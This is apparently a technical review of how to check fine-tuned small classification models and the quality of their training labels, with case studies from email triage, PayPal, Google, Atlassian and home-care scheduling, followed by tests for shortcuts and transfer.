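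The best evidence for the decision models came from rare message types, though it was weak. The training emails included only 7 commercial offers and 8 spam messages, and the word-count classifier never predicted either type. The larger decision model, trained on all the labels, found spam with both seeds. Its macro-F1 on message type was 0.581, compared with 0.406 for word counts. But the test set contained only two spam emails, which account for nearly two thirds of the gap.

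The most accurate system isn't necessarily the most useful. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026), an earlier study of 231 emails from the same inbox, compared a similar word-count classifier with models that had no training on the owner's labels. The classifier was the most accurate on every question, but it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, while the best language model ignored only 3. However, that language model created 19 unnecessary tasks, compared with the classifier's 2. A cut-off that gave more weight to missed emails reduced the number the classifier missed from 12 to 7. Which system is more useful depends mostly on how much the owner minds missing an email.

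In the earlier study, two other people also labelled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's answers. They agreed closely with the owner on message type, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.86, but hardly better than chance on whether an email needed a reply, with kappas of 0.15 and 0.05. The owner marked 18 of the 60 as needing a reply, while the other two marked only 5 each. Lucca concludes that this label reflects the owner's personal threshold more than anything in the text. When Lucca used the two outsiders' labels as the correct answers, the word-count classifier no longer ranked first on urgency or on any of the three switches. Part of its advantage therefore came from having learned the owner's conventions.

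For a personal assistant, that is probably what the owner wants. In the later test, "needs a reply" was the word-count classifier's most accurate switch, at 0.963, compared with 0.915 and 0.904 for the fine-tuned decision models. But the owner's labels alone couldn't show whether the classifier recognised requests or had learned which senders and phrases this owner tends to answer. Only the outsiders' labels gave some indication, and they covered just 60 emails.

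Another problem with the owner's labels is that the owner reviewed proposals from models instead of labelling from scratch. In the first round, the owner kept 110 of 115 proposed types. In the third round, which supplied 491 of the 722 emails, the first proposal on the screen came from the word-count classifier. The anchoring experiments suggest that people adopt many such proposals, including wrong ones. If the proposals covered the switches, they would have pulled both the training and the test labels towards answers that a word-count classifier tends to give. For this reason, Lucca treats the classifier's leads on the enlarged set of emails as upper bounds. Anchoring can't fully explain the classifier's performance, since the classifier fell slightly behind on message type, where the same bias should have helped it.

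### A judge of coding sessions at PayPal

PayPal trains coding models on records of its engineers' sessions with an AI coding assistant. It has about 148,000 records and needs to decide which to use. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision model PayPal built to sort them. The model classifies each session by whether it is mainly hands-on software engineering, whether it is specific to PayPal's own systems, and which of eight kinds of work it is.

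The model reads a short summary of each session, produced by a script, rather than the session itself. The summary contains the first 200 characters of the opening request, the numbers of turns, tool calls and errors, a count for each tool, the file types and frameworks involved, and whether the assistant ran tests, built the program or committed code. A frontier model, one of the most capable language models, supplied the training and test labels from the same summaries, without human reviewers.

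PayPal's existing session labels came from a process that applied simple rules first and sent the remaining cases to language models. To check these labels, the team had two frontier models independently sort 500 sessions into the same 14 categories. The two models agreed on 376 sessions, and the existing label matched their answer on only 101 of those (27%).

Weng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to drift, as models, prompts and categories changed over time. Some labels may also have been wrong from the start, because smaller, faster models had filled some of the gaps. The two fresh judges could also share errors. Whatever the cause, a decision model trained on the stored labels would have learned a very different standard from the one PayPal's current judges apply. An in-distribution test would not have exposed the problem, because its answers would have come from the same stored labels.

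The team therefore trained on new labels, using LoRA and a new output head, a small network that compares the model's internal state with each option. It tested two sizes of model on 200 held-out sessions, then found that 56 of these overlapped with the training data. Half had been in an earlier training set, and the other half had summaries identical to those of different training sessions. The table gives agreement with the frontier model's labels, with and without the overlapping sessions.

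| Question | 4B, all 200 | 4B, without overlap | 27B, all 200 | 27B, without overlap | Open 4B model before PayPal's training, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on engineering? | 85.0% | 81.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 68.1% |
| Specific to PayPal? | 91.0% | 88.9% | 92.5% | 91.0% | 76.4% |
| Which of eight kinds? | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.7% | 47.2% |

Removing the overlapping sessions lowered the trained models' scores by 1.5 to 3.8 points. Those sessions were easier. Even the open model, which had never seen any of PayPal's sessions and so could not have memorised them, lost 5.1 points on the second question. Training still improved scores after the overlapping sessions were removed.

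These scores are probably near the highest that the labels allow, at least on the yes-or-no questions. When the frontier model labelled 177 sessions a second time, it changed its answer on 15 of them (8.5%). The 4B and 27B models' scores were too close to tell apart with 200 sessions.

The trial's evidence on cost is quite convincing. Judging 1,000 sessions costs about $0.06 in computing time with the 4B model, compared with $6.30 with the frontier model. The small model can therefore sort every new session, whereas the frontier model would have needed about 73 hours and $1,000 to go through them all once. With the small model, the sessions also never leave the company.

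It is much less clear that the model recognises coding work. The labelling model saw only the summary, so when a summary is misleading, both models can make the same mistake and be counted as agreeing. Tool counts and file types also often don't show whether an edit added a feature or changed an existing one. Of 18 sessions labelled as new features, the 4B model found 2 and the 27B model found 3. PayPal could find out how often the summaries are misleading by asking engineers to read and label some full sessions.

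A simple rule that labelled a session as coding work if it involved any file type or an editing tool was right on 67.4% of the non-overlapping sessions, almost the same accuracy as the open model before PayPal trained it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a lightweight classifier on the summaries for comparison. Lucca's results suggest that this comparison matters, and such a classifier should work well on summaries made mostly of counts.

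An earlier stage of the project showed that a model can reach high agreement on the questions it was trained on and still be unable to answer a different question about the same sessions. Before training on the eight-way question, the team had trained versions of both models on the two yes-or-no questions alone. The 27B version reached 97% and 98% agreement on those, using an earlier and apparently easier test set. On 100 eight-way questions it scored 14%, where guessing would score 12.5%. Its output head had started from random weights and had been trained only on the two yes-or-no questions. The 4B version, whose head came from the open model and already handled other questions, scored 52%, compared with 59% for the open model itself.

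### A few hundred expert labels at Google

Google's trial is the clearest case here of an organisation replacing cheap labels with expensive ones. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) fine-tuned two small language models to detect unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. They compared about 100,000 crowdworker labels with a few hundred from policy experts, on an easier task and a harder one.

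The experts labelled pairs of similar ads that a language model had classified differently, rather than a random sample. To find these pairs, the model first used a written prompt to sort a large number of ads into clickbait and harmless ones. Software then grouped similar ads within each category and picked pairs with opposite labels from places where groups from the two categories overlapped. Roughly half of the experts' labels went into fine-tuning and the rest into testing. The fine-tuned model then replaced the original one, and the process repeated until the results stopped improving after five or six rounds. By then, the easier task had about 400 training examples and the harder one about 250.

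Krause and Chang measured agreement with kappa, because even experts disagree about some ads and there is no independent answer key.

| Agreement (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8B model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |
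| 3.25B model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model did far better with a few hundred expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels, and agreed with the experts almost as well as the crowdworkers did. The smaller model gained nothing from the expert labels, so label quality evidently wasn't limiting its performance.

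In Krause and Chang's experience, experts' labels need a pairwise kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. The harder task had a kappa of 0.78 and the larger model still improved on that task, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. Even so, many organisations might not reach it. The owner of Lucca's inbox and the two outsiders would have met it on message type but fallen far below it on whether an email needed a reply.

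The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better labels. The expert set also consisted of borderline cases, and about 40% of its ads broke the rules, compared with about 5% in the crowd set. Either difference could help a model even if crowdworkers had labelled both sets. To separate these effects, Google could have asked crowdworkers to label the same few hundred ads that the experts labelled.

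The test also favoured the models trained on expert labels, because its cases came from the same selection process and the same experts as their training data. The models trained on crowd labels had to generalise to different labellers and a much higher share of borderline ads. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on similar borderline cases or learning the experts' conventions. That still benefits Google, because its experts decide what the advertising policy means, but another company with the same written policy might see a smaller gain.

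### A label made by the workflow at Atlassian

Atlassian, a software company, has an assistant that comments on proposed code changes before engineers merge them. A language model writes the comments, and a small encoder, the comment ranker, decides which ones to post. Atlassian trained the ranker on labels inferred from engineers' later edits, not recorded by reviewers. A comment counts as resolved if the engineer who proposed the change later edited the line it was attached to. The ranker reads only the comment's text, not the code, and predicts the probability of such an edit.

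This gives the company a large supply of free labels. Atlassian trained the first version of the ranker on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of code repositories. When it extended the assistant to all its internal repositories, the share of posted comments that led to an edit fell from about 40% to 33%. The company retrained the ranker on about 53,000 comments from the wider set, and the share returned to about 40%.

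Atlassian describes this as data drift, but the main change was in which repositories the ranker served, so the first version had in effect failed a transfer test. Engineers in the new repositories may have responded to different comments, or the comments may have concerned different kinds of problem. Retraining restored the measured result but did not show which explanation was correct.

By contrast, when Atlassian replaced the language model that wrote the comments, the share of resolved comments stayed about the same, even though the ranker had learned only from the old model's comments. This suggests that the ranker had not simply learned the old model's style. But better comments from the new model could have hidden a decline in the ranker's own performance.

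All these comparisons measure success by the label that the ranker learned to predict. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.7% of the assistant's comments were resolved in one week of July 2025, compared with 44.45% of human reviewers' comments. These figures suggest that the assistant is nearly as good as a person, provided that an edited line is a sign of a good comment. It may not be, for several reasons.

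An engineer can edit a line without fixing the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a function accepts negative quantities. If the engineer only reformats the line, the comment becomes outdated but the fault remains. Alenezi built artificial revision histories for 441 such concerns and used automatic tests to check whether each fault was still there. A rule based on edited lines classified the concern as resolved in 72.9% of the versions that still had the fault. Alenezi made the histories to study this kind of failure, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens at Atlassian. Lines in unfinished code also change for unrelated reasons, so measuring how many edits the comments caused would require a comparison with similar lines that had no comment.

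A good comment can also get a negative label, because an engineer might fix the problem in another file, or agree with the comment but leave the work for later. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* summarises a study by Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, in which a language model sorted comments by subject. Engineers resolved 36% to 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. They were less likely to resolve design comments within the same proposed change, because these often need broader work or more discussion.

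A ranker trained on this label may learn to score design comments lower, even when they are sound. As with the 20-yuan refund rule, whether this is an artefact depends on what the ranker is for. If Atlassian wants comments that engineers will act on immediately, the ranker has learned the right thing, but if it wants comments that identify the most important problems, the labels contain case-dependent noise.

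The ranker may also limit what later rankers can learn. Engineers can't respond to a comment the ranker holds back, so that comment never gets a meaningful label. This is the selective-labels problem again, and posting a small random sample of rejected comments would reduce it.

Merge times provide some evidence of usefulness that doesn't rely on the label. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that proposed changes with comments from the assistant took a median of 14.4 hours to merge, compared with 20.7 hours for those without. The engineers didn't assign comments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but merge times also fell after the company introduced the assistant widely. These figures concern the whole assistant, so they don't show how much the ranker contributed.

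### Asking someone who hasn't seen the labels

A small number of independent labels can make it possible to detect differences that are not visible in the stored labels. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a scheduling system for home-care agencies. When a client's shift needs filling, a language model decides for each caregiver whether the agency should offer them the shift. Wang fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 11,621 of these recorded decisions, so the training labels again came from a model. The fine-tuned model matched the recorded decision in 91.3% of 880 new cases.

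Wang then asked a professional scheduler to judge 192 of the cases without knowing what either model had decided. They included all 77 on which the fine-tuned model and the record disagreed. The scheduler agreed with the fine-tuned model on 48 of those and with the record on 29. After weighting the sample to represent all 880 cases, Wang estimated that the fine-tuned model was right 88.8% of the time and the recorded decisions 86.6%.

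The scheduler's answers also showed that the fine-tuned model and the recorded decisions erred in different ways. Judged by the record, the fine-tuned model seemed no more lenient than the original. It approved 23.2% of the caregivers rejected in the record, and the original approved 21.8% when Wang reran it. Judged by the scheduler, the fine-tuned model wrongly approved 27.3% of unsuitable caregivers, compared with 19.9% for the recorded decisions, but it wrongly rejected only 2.4% of suitable ones, compared with 9.8%. An agency that checked only agreement with the record would not have known that using the fine-tuned model meant contacting more caregivers its schedulers would leave out.

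Wang also reran the original model on 150 cases to estimate how noisy the recorded decisions were. It gave the same answer on only 72.7% of them. If the differences were pure chance, with the model approving a given case with probability $q$ each time, two runs would agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, and no other model could match the record more often than the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. Self-agreement of 72.7% would then limit any model to about 84% agreement with the record, or about 88% at the top of the 95% interval. The fine-tuned model reached 91.3%, so the repeat runs must have differed systematically from the original ones. The 72.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to the noise in the training labels.

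One scheduler's opinion is also an imperfect standard. Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than language models do, even when everyone on the list is suitable. Some of the apparent wrong approvals may therefore reflect a convention about how many people to contact rather than misjudgements of particular caregivers. The leniency may also have come from the training data. Before fine-tuning, Wang removed recorded rejections that didn't cite a definite conflict, so the training data contained fewer rejections than the original system had produced. Training a second model on the unfiltered record would show whether the filtering caused the leniency.

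## Tests that separate judgment from conventions and shortcuts

A second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the labels, like the home-care scheduler's, is probably the best check on a model, but it takes expert time. Other tests need few or no new labels. They change what the model can see, or whose decisions it has to match, and check whether its answers change the way a judgment of the case would.

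### What labels add to an untrained model

A model that has never seen an organisation's labels is a useful starting point, since its mistakes indicate what the labels could teach. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the predictors from 24 papers with Jev, which matched the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. It matched all 8 methods that had not learned from the paper's own labels, but only 4 of the 38 that had.

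Šuppa and Kopčan named an unstated annotation convention as the main cause on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. One of the 18 sets sorts 900 hateful posts into six kinds. Its annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, which few people would guess from the name. They gave this label to 150 posts and Jev gave it to 85, so Jev missed at least 65 of the 150.

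These attributions are informed opinions. A language model proposed a cause for each shortfall, and one author checked the proposals and kept 27 of the 34. Only 5 of the 18 attributions to conventions were rated "high" confidence. The list of possible causes also omitted workflow artefacts, so if a trained method had beaten Jev by exploiting one, the shortfall would have been attributed to another cause, quite possibly "conventions".

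Šuppa and Kopčan tested their explanation by adding 65 sentences that state a convention, such as a rule for when to choose "neutral", to the original questions. The average score rose by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Conventions therefore explain some of the improvement, but a full search for better questions added 14.4 points, so most of it came from something else. On the hateful posts, one set of added sentences lowered the score by 0.8 points and another raised it by 2.5.

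In at least one case, the original question already included the annotators' convention. The task was to say how two events in a news story relate in time, and the rule was to choose a specific relation only with 80% confidence that the writer intended it. Jev scored 54.4 on this question, compared with 68.6 for the paper's method. One of the rewritten questions left the rule out, and Jev scored 62.4 on it with the help of a small regression fitted to 400 labels. Jev may have been unable to apply the rule, or may have lacked information about how often annotators defaulted to "vague".

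The next experiment covered 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short of the paper's method, and measured how much of that gap four approaches could close with 500 training labels. Calibration changes only how readily Jev picks each option. In the question search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the question, and a regression turns Jev's answers into a label. The other two approaches fine-tune a different model. Calibration used only 400 of the labels, while the other approaches also used a separate set to choose between versions.

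| Approach | Median share of the gap closed, 13 tasks | Score on the hateful posts (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with the original question | 0% | 41.9 |
| Calibration | 23% | 50.3 |
| Optimised questions | 72% | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 56.2 |
| LoRA on a 27-billion-parameter model | 97% | 63.5 |
| The paper's method, all its training labels | 100% | 60.0 |

The LoRA result suggests that a model can learn from a few hundred labels most of what the published methods learned from full training sets. But that model is far larger than a typical small decision model and was trained only once. The encoders are closer in size to Laya and did about as well as the optimised questions. Šuppa and Kopčan chose 8 of the 13 tasks because conventions seemed to cause large gaps in them, so fine-tuning might add less on other tasks.

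Some of what labels add is information about how often annotators use each category, rather than their conventions for applying it. On the hateful posts, calibration alone closed almost half of the gap. Calibration can teach a model that annotators used "Incitement to Violence" more often than Jev did, but not what the label covers. Those frequencies would become misleading if the mix of posts changed.

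All these scores measure agreement with annotators from the same source as the training labels, so a method that had learned the annotators' shortcuts would close the gap just as well as one that had learned their conventions. People can at least read the optimised questions. Of the 24 that the search selected for the eight chosen tasks, 16 stated a convention in words. A manager could easily spot a rule such as "approve if the item costs under 20 yuan" in a question, but couldn't find it in the matrices that LoRA adds to a model.

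### Predicting the label without the content

The best-known shortcuts in language data come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers built two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by showing crowdworkers a sentence and asking them to write three more, one for each answer. One worker read about a woman selling bamboo sticks who was talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote that at least three people were on the dock, which follows from the original sentence, and that the woman was selling the sticks to provide for her family, which the original sentence leaves open.

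The first of these leaves out detail and the second adds a motive. If many workers do the same, a model can guess the answer from the second sentence without reading the first. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the second sentences alone, and it did far better than always giving the most common answer. They called such patterns annotation artefacts and suspected that the way researchers had framed the writing task caused them. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) adds that workers may fall back on fixed writing strategies to save effort.

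Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer. They argued that every new dataset should come with this baseline. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar patterns in sentences written by three language models, so replacing crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also worked much better on the other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns.

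The crowdworkers wrote text to fit an answer, whereas a buyer describes a cracked teapot before any reviewer has made a decision. In a review queue, shortcuts are therefore more likely to be in the other fields of the case record than in the buyer's description.

To look for shortcuts, an engineer divides the fields into content, such as the photograph and the chat log, and metadata, such as price, account history, hour and team. The engineer trains a simple classifier on the metadata alone and compares it on held-out rows with the full model and with a rule that always gives the most common answer. If the metadata classifier comes close to the full model, the labels are largely predictable without the content. This test would have been difficult to apply to PayPal's session summaries, which were mostly metadata.

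A high score from a metadata-only model shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the full model uses it. In the earlier queue-flag example, the flag alone matched nearly as many labels as a perfect reading of the content did. To investigate further, the engineer can take the held-out cases where metadata and content suggest different answers and have someone judge them without seeing the labels. A low score is evidence only against shortcuts in the tested fields, since the content can contain others.

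Anything added to a file after the decision is especially dangerous. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) checked earlier datasets for predicting whether a conference accepts a paper. In one, every accepted paper named its authors but only 0.6% of the rejected ones did, because the accepted papers were final versions and the rejected ones were anonymous submissions. A model could score almost perfectly on that dataset by checking for names.

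Hiding an obvious clue may not remove every trace of it. For the 2024 round of one conference, Konan and colleagues could get only the final versions of accepted papers. They blanked out the names and affiliations, but a model that read page images still did suspiciously well. Adding the authors' names had pushed the text down the page, and the blanked files kept that layout. Konan and colleagues dropped the whole year from their data. A refund office could have the same problem if approved claims get an extra form or a different file name.

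### PaperScorer and the look of a paper

After removing such clues, Konan and colleagues trained models to predict decisions by human committees at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used about 25,000 submissions, half of them accepted. The main models have 7 billion parameters and read either the extracted text or images of the pages.

| What the model receives | Accuracy on ICLR papers |
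|---|---|
| Counts such as length, references and figure mentions | 61.1% |
| Extracted text | 66.0% |
| Ten pages shrunk into one image | 66.1% |
| Full page images | 68.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. Konan and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 80%, because different committees often disagree about the same paper. That estimate is rough because it relies on one historical experiment.

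The first row is a version of the metadata test. The best model beats guessing by 18 points, and a simple regression on counts gets 11 of those. The strongest single predictor is the paper's length. On a second set of papers from arXiv, a public archive, a model using the counts scored 62.5% and one using page images scored 77.5%. Papers in that set are labelled accepted if they appear in a conference's proceedings, and "rejected" if they use a conference's template but don't appear in its proceedings, so some of the "rejected" labels are probably wrong.

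Konan and colleagues conjecture that page images work better than text because they preserve a paper's overall look. Their main evidence is that shrinking the images lowered decision accuracy by only 2.2 points, although the underlying model, before training on decisions, could read about 80% of the text on full pages and only about 30% in the shrunken version.

This supports the conjecture, but other explanations remain. The shrunken image still shows some readable text, the paper's length and its number of figures. The figures also contain results, which are part of the content. Konan and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of appearance from that of the remaining text. A more direct test would be to lay out the same words and figures in two different ways and compare the model's answers. This should be feasible because they already rebuild the arXiv papers from their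 source files.

A paper's appearance may predict acceptance without influencing the committees' decisions, because careful researchers may both do better work and produce tidier papers. Testing whether appearance influences committees would require randomly assigning them differently presented versions of the same paper.

Whether presentation counts as an artefact also depends on what the model is used for. ICLR reviewers score presentation separately, so a model that predicts their decisions should probably give it some weight. But giving weight to presentation could mislead an organisation that used the model to find the most important research.

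The cross-source results suggest that some of what the model learned is specific to its training source. On the full arXiv set, the model trained on ICLR papers recognised only about half of the accepted papers. When the cut-off was moved, it recognised more accepted papers but fewer rejected ones, so accuracy stayed about the same.

### Changing one fact at a time

Unlike the metadata test, which checks the labels, an edit test checks the trained model. Someone changes only one fact in a real case. Some edits should change the right answer, such as replacing "arrived cracked" with "arrived whole", while others shouldn't, such as changing the hour of the claim. A person who knows the criterion writes down the right answer for each version before the model is run on it. The model fails if its answer stays the same after an edit that should change it, or changes after one that shouldn't.

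Both versions go to the same trained model, so differences between seeds can't explain a change. Repeating the test with several seeds is still worthwhile, because one model may have learned a shortcut that another has not. With a hosted model, the tester should also send some unedited cases twice. When Šuppa and Kopčan did this with Jev, 173 of 6,324 labels changed (2.7%), almost all of them low-confidence answers.

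Konan and colleagues tested edits of the second kind on their text model. They chose 30 accepted papers that reviewers had marked down for presentation and that the model placed just below the cut-off, with an acceptance probability of 0.45 to 0.50. An AI agent rewrote one section at a time and was allowed to improve the wording and structure but not to change any results. The gains were largest for the experiments and discussion sections, at 5.4–6.1%, and smallest for the introduction and background, at about 4%.

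Gains of this size could move many borderline papers above 0.50, so the text model evidently responds to writing. But the figures may overstate how much. The comparison between sections uses the largest change over four attempts, and the largest of four random changes would usually be positive too. The experiment also had no comparison group with trivial edits. *PaperScorer* describes the procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that the agent received the model's score after each attempt and in another that it didn't. An agent that saw the scores could have searched for wording that this particular model scores highly.

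These edits also can't settle the conjecture about a paper's look, since the text model's input doesn't include layout, but they do give a hint about how it scores substance. Adding evidence from tables and figures to the discussion section lowered the score more than any other type of edit, while improving the narrative there raised it the most. This might be consistent with good writing advice, because a discussion should interpret results rather than repeat them, but it's not the pattern one would hope for in a model meant to judge evidence.

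### Holding out whole reviewers

An ordinary test set contains cases from the same reviewers as the training set, so a model can score better by learning their personal habits. The alternative is to test the model on all of one reviewer's cases and train it on everyone else's. Mor Geva and colleagues recommended this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), after finding that language models often did worse on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data. Those annotators had written the examples, so a model could recognise their style. Refund reviewers don't write the claims, but a model could still identify them from their notes, their shift or the type of goods they handle.

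A drop in agreement on a held-out reviewer doesn't by itself show that the model learned reviewers' habits, because colleagues may disagree with that reviewer just as often. Suppose the model agrees with reviewers on 91% of cases in an ordinary test but on only 84% when one reviewer is held out. If colleagues who judge the same cases also agree with that reviewer 84% of the time, the model is doing as well as a typical colleague. If they agree 91% of the time, the model has probably relied on something that works only for the reviewers in its training data. To make this comparison, the office needs some cases that several people have judged independently.

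In the mental-health stigma study described earlier, a model that matched the average rate of the two experienced annotators would mark about 27% of items as stigmatising. The new annotator marked 66.7%, so the model and the new annotator would disagree on at least 39% of items, however good the model was. The gap would show that they differed in how readily they marked items as stigmatising, but not whose labels were correct.

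Holding out a whole team or office catches habits that its members share, and is the better choice when each team handles different cases. But if every team has the same artefact, splitting the data by team cannot reveal it. The 20-yuan rule applies across the whole refund queue, so a model that had learned it would do equally well on every held-out reviewer's labels.

### Renaming the options

In a Jev-style request, each option has a name, such as "escalate", and a definition, in which the developer writes the rule. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, by Azizi and colleagues, tests whether open models follow the name or the definition. The researchers generated support tickets from templates, with rules such as escalating a ticket if a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund. Only the definitions contained the rule, and software computed the right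 answers. The table shows accuracy with different names attached to the same definitions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | "Escalate" and "hold" | "A" and "B" | Names exchanged | Original names, no definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 74.2% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 56.9% |
| Laya, standard version | 79.1% | 86.9% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 50.0% |
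| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 78.9% | 90.9% | 83.5% | 50.0% |

Meaningful names made three of the four models less accurate. On ordinary classification tasks, where the names are good clues, Laya's typed-decisions version scored 85.6% without definitions and 84.9% with them. When the names on those tasks contradicted the definitions, it scored 13.6%.

The weakness came from the input format. Laya's software writes each option as its name followed by its definition, whereas VON's leaves the name out. Azizi and colleagues changed both formats without changing either model's weights. When they removed the names from Laya's input, the typed-decisions version scored 89.1% on the tickets whatever the options were called. VON developed the same weakness when they added names to its input.

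The test takes two requests per case, with the same case and definitions but different option names. If the probabilities differ, the names are affecting the decision. A second check is to send the question with an empty case and see how often the model gives that same answer on real cases. Laya's typed-decisions version did so on 63% of tickets when the options had meaningful names, and on 52% when they were called "A" and "B". A perfect model would match on 50%, since the right answers were evenly split.

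When names contradicted definitions, this version of Laya was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. A correct answer had a 24% chance of having higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 81% normally. Checking only low-confidence decisions therefore won't catch the problem.

This weakness may also explain some of Jev's shortfalls. Šuppa and Kopčan quoted the papers' label definitions in their questions, so Jev may sometimes have been given a convention but followed the option's name instead, a possibility they mention. Azizi and colleagues didn't test Jev, but another study, described earlier, found that swapping "yes" and "no" made Jev much less accurate.

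The renaming test is harder to interpret after fine-tuning. If every training row has the options "approve" and "reject", the model may associate the office's conventions with those words. Renaming the options could then remove useful knowledge along with the bias. If the decisions change, the model isn't relying on the definitions alone, but it could have learned either a convention or an artefact.

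Passing this or other consistency tests is weak evidence of good judgment. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), which shares its name with the accuracy test that Li and Wagle used, checked 21 open models against 50 rules that don't require knowing the right answer. One rule is that the probabilities that a customer asks for a refund and that they don't should add up to 1. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A baseline that ignored the case and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance. A refund model that used only the price could be just as consistent.

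### The tests on refund claims

Suppose the refund office asks its model whether the goods fell short of what the seller promised, and fears that the model has learned the 20-yuan rule instead. A metadata classifier would show that price and account history predict many of the labels. That would justify looking further, but price could also be related to real faults, since cheap goods might break more often.

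An edit test can distinguish the two possibilities if it changes both the price and the damage. The table shows four versions of one claim. It assumes that a model with the price rule approves every claim for goods priced at 20 yuan or less and judges claims for more expensive goods correctly.

| Version of the claim | Right answer | Model that judges the goods | Model with the price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
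| 15 yuan, arrived cracked | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 15 yuan, arrived whole, buyer changed their mind | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| 60 yuan, arrived cracked | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 60 yuan, arrived whole, buyer changed their mind | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The models differ only on the second version. An engineer who changed only the prices in genuine claims for broken goods would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that price had no influence. If the question were whether the platform should pay, approving the second version would be correct.

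The supervisor's hours need a different test. If approvals are more common when no supervisor is on duty, a classifier that sees only the hour will predict the labels better than always guessing the most common one. Buyers might bring different kinds of claim at night, so the next step is to change only the hour in each row and run the fine-tuned model again. The hour has no bearing on the goods or the payment policy, so if the model's decisions change more than they do when it is run twice on the same row, it has learned an artefact.

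If the export omits the hour, the office can hold out the night shift's decisions for testing instead. A model trained only on daytime decisions would reject some claims that the night shift approved, and approve few that it rejected. The same pattern would appear if night reviewers were more lenient, so day reviewers should judge a sample of the night claims without seeing the recorded decisions.

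Renaming "approve" and "reject" would show whether the written definition affects the decision. If it doesn't, rewriting the definition to exclude buyers who changed their minds won't correct the wrong approvals. Renaming would not expose either artefact, because a model can follow the price or the hour whatever the options are called.

The edited claims also show where new labels would be most useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 held-out claims, the model that judged the goods and the model that had learned the price rule gave different decisions on only 60, all for cheap items with nothing wrong. Reviewing 100 claims at random would cover about six of these, while reviewing 100 claims for cheap items with no visible fault could cover most of them.

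## Transfer tests on new questions, formats and sources

A refund model that has learned the 20-yuan rule can pass any test drawn from its own queue, but a transfer test may show that it relies on this rule. A lower score on new cases could mean that the model relied on something peculiar to its training source, but the new cases may also be harder, or their labels may follow a different convention. Running an untrained model on both sets of cases helps distinguish these causes. If its score falls just as far, the new cases are probably harder.

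### Four judges on each other's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examines the limitations of four published judges, which are language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to evaluate chatbot answers. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus grades one answer at a time, and Auto-J can do either. GPT-4 wrote the training labels for JudgeLM and Prometheus, GPT-3.5 wrote them for PandaLM, and people wrote them for Auto-J. People also labelled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests, while GPT-4 labelled the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each judge matched the test labels.

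| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Multi-turn dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 66.9 |

On their own tests, JudgeLM came within 2 points of GPT-4 and Auto-J came within 4. On Prometheus's test, where models assign grades, Prometheus's grades correlated with the labels at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's.

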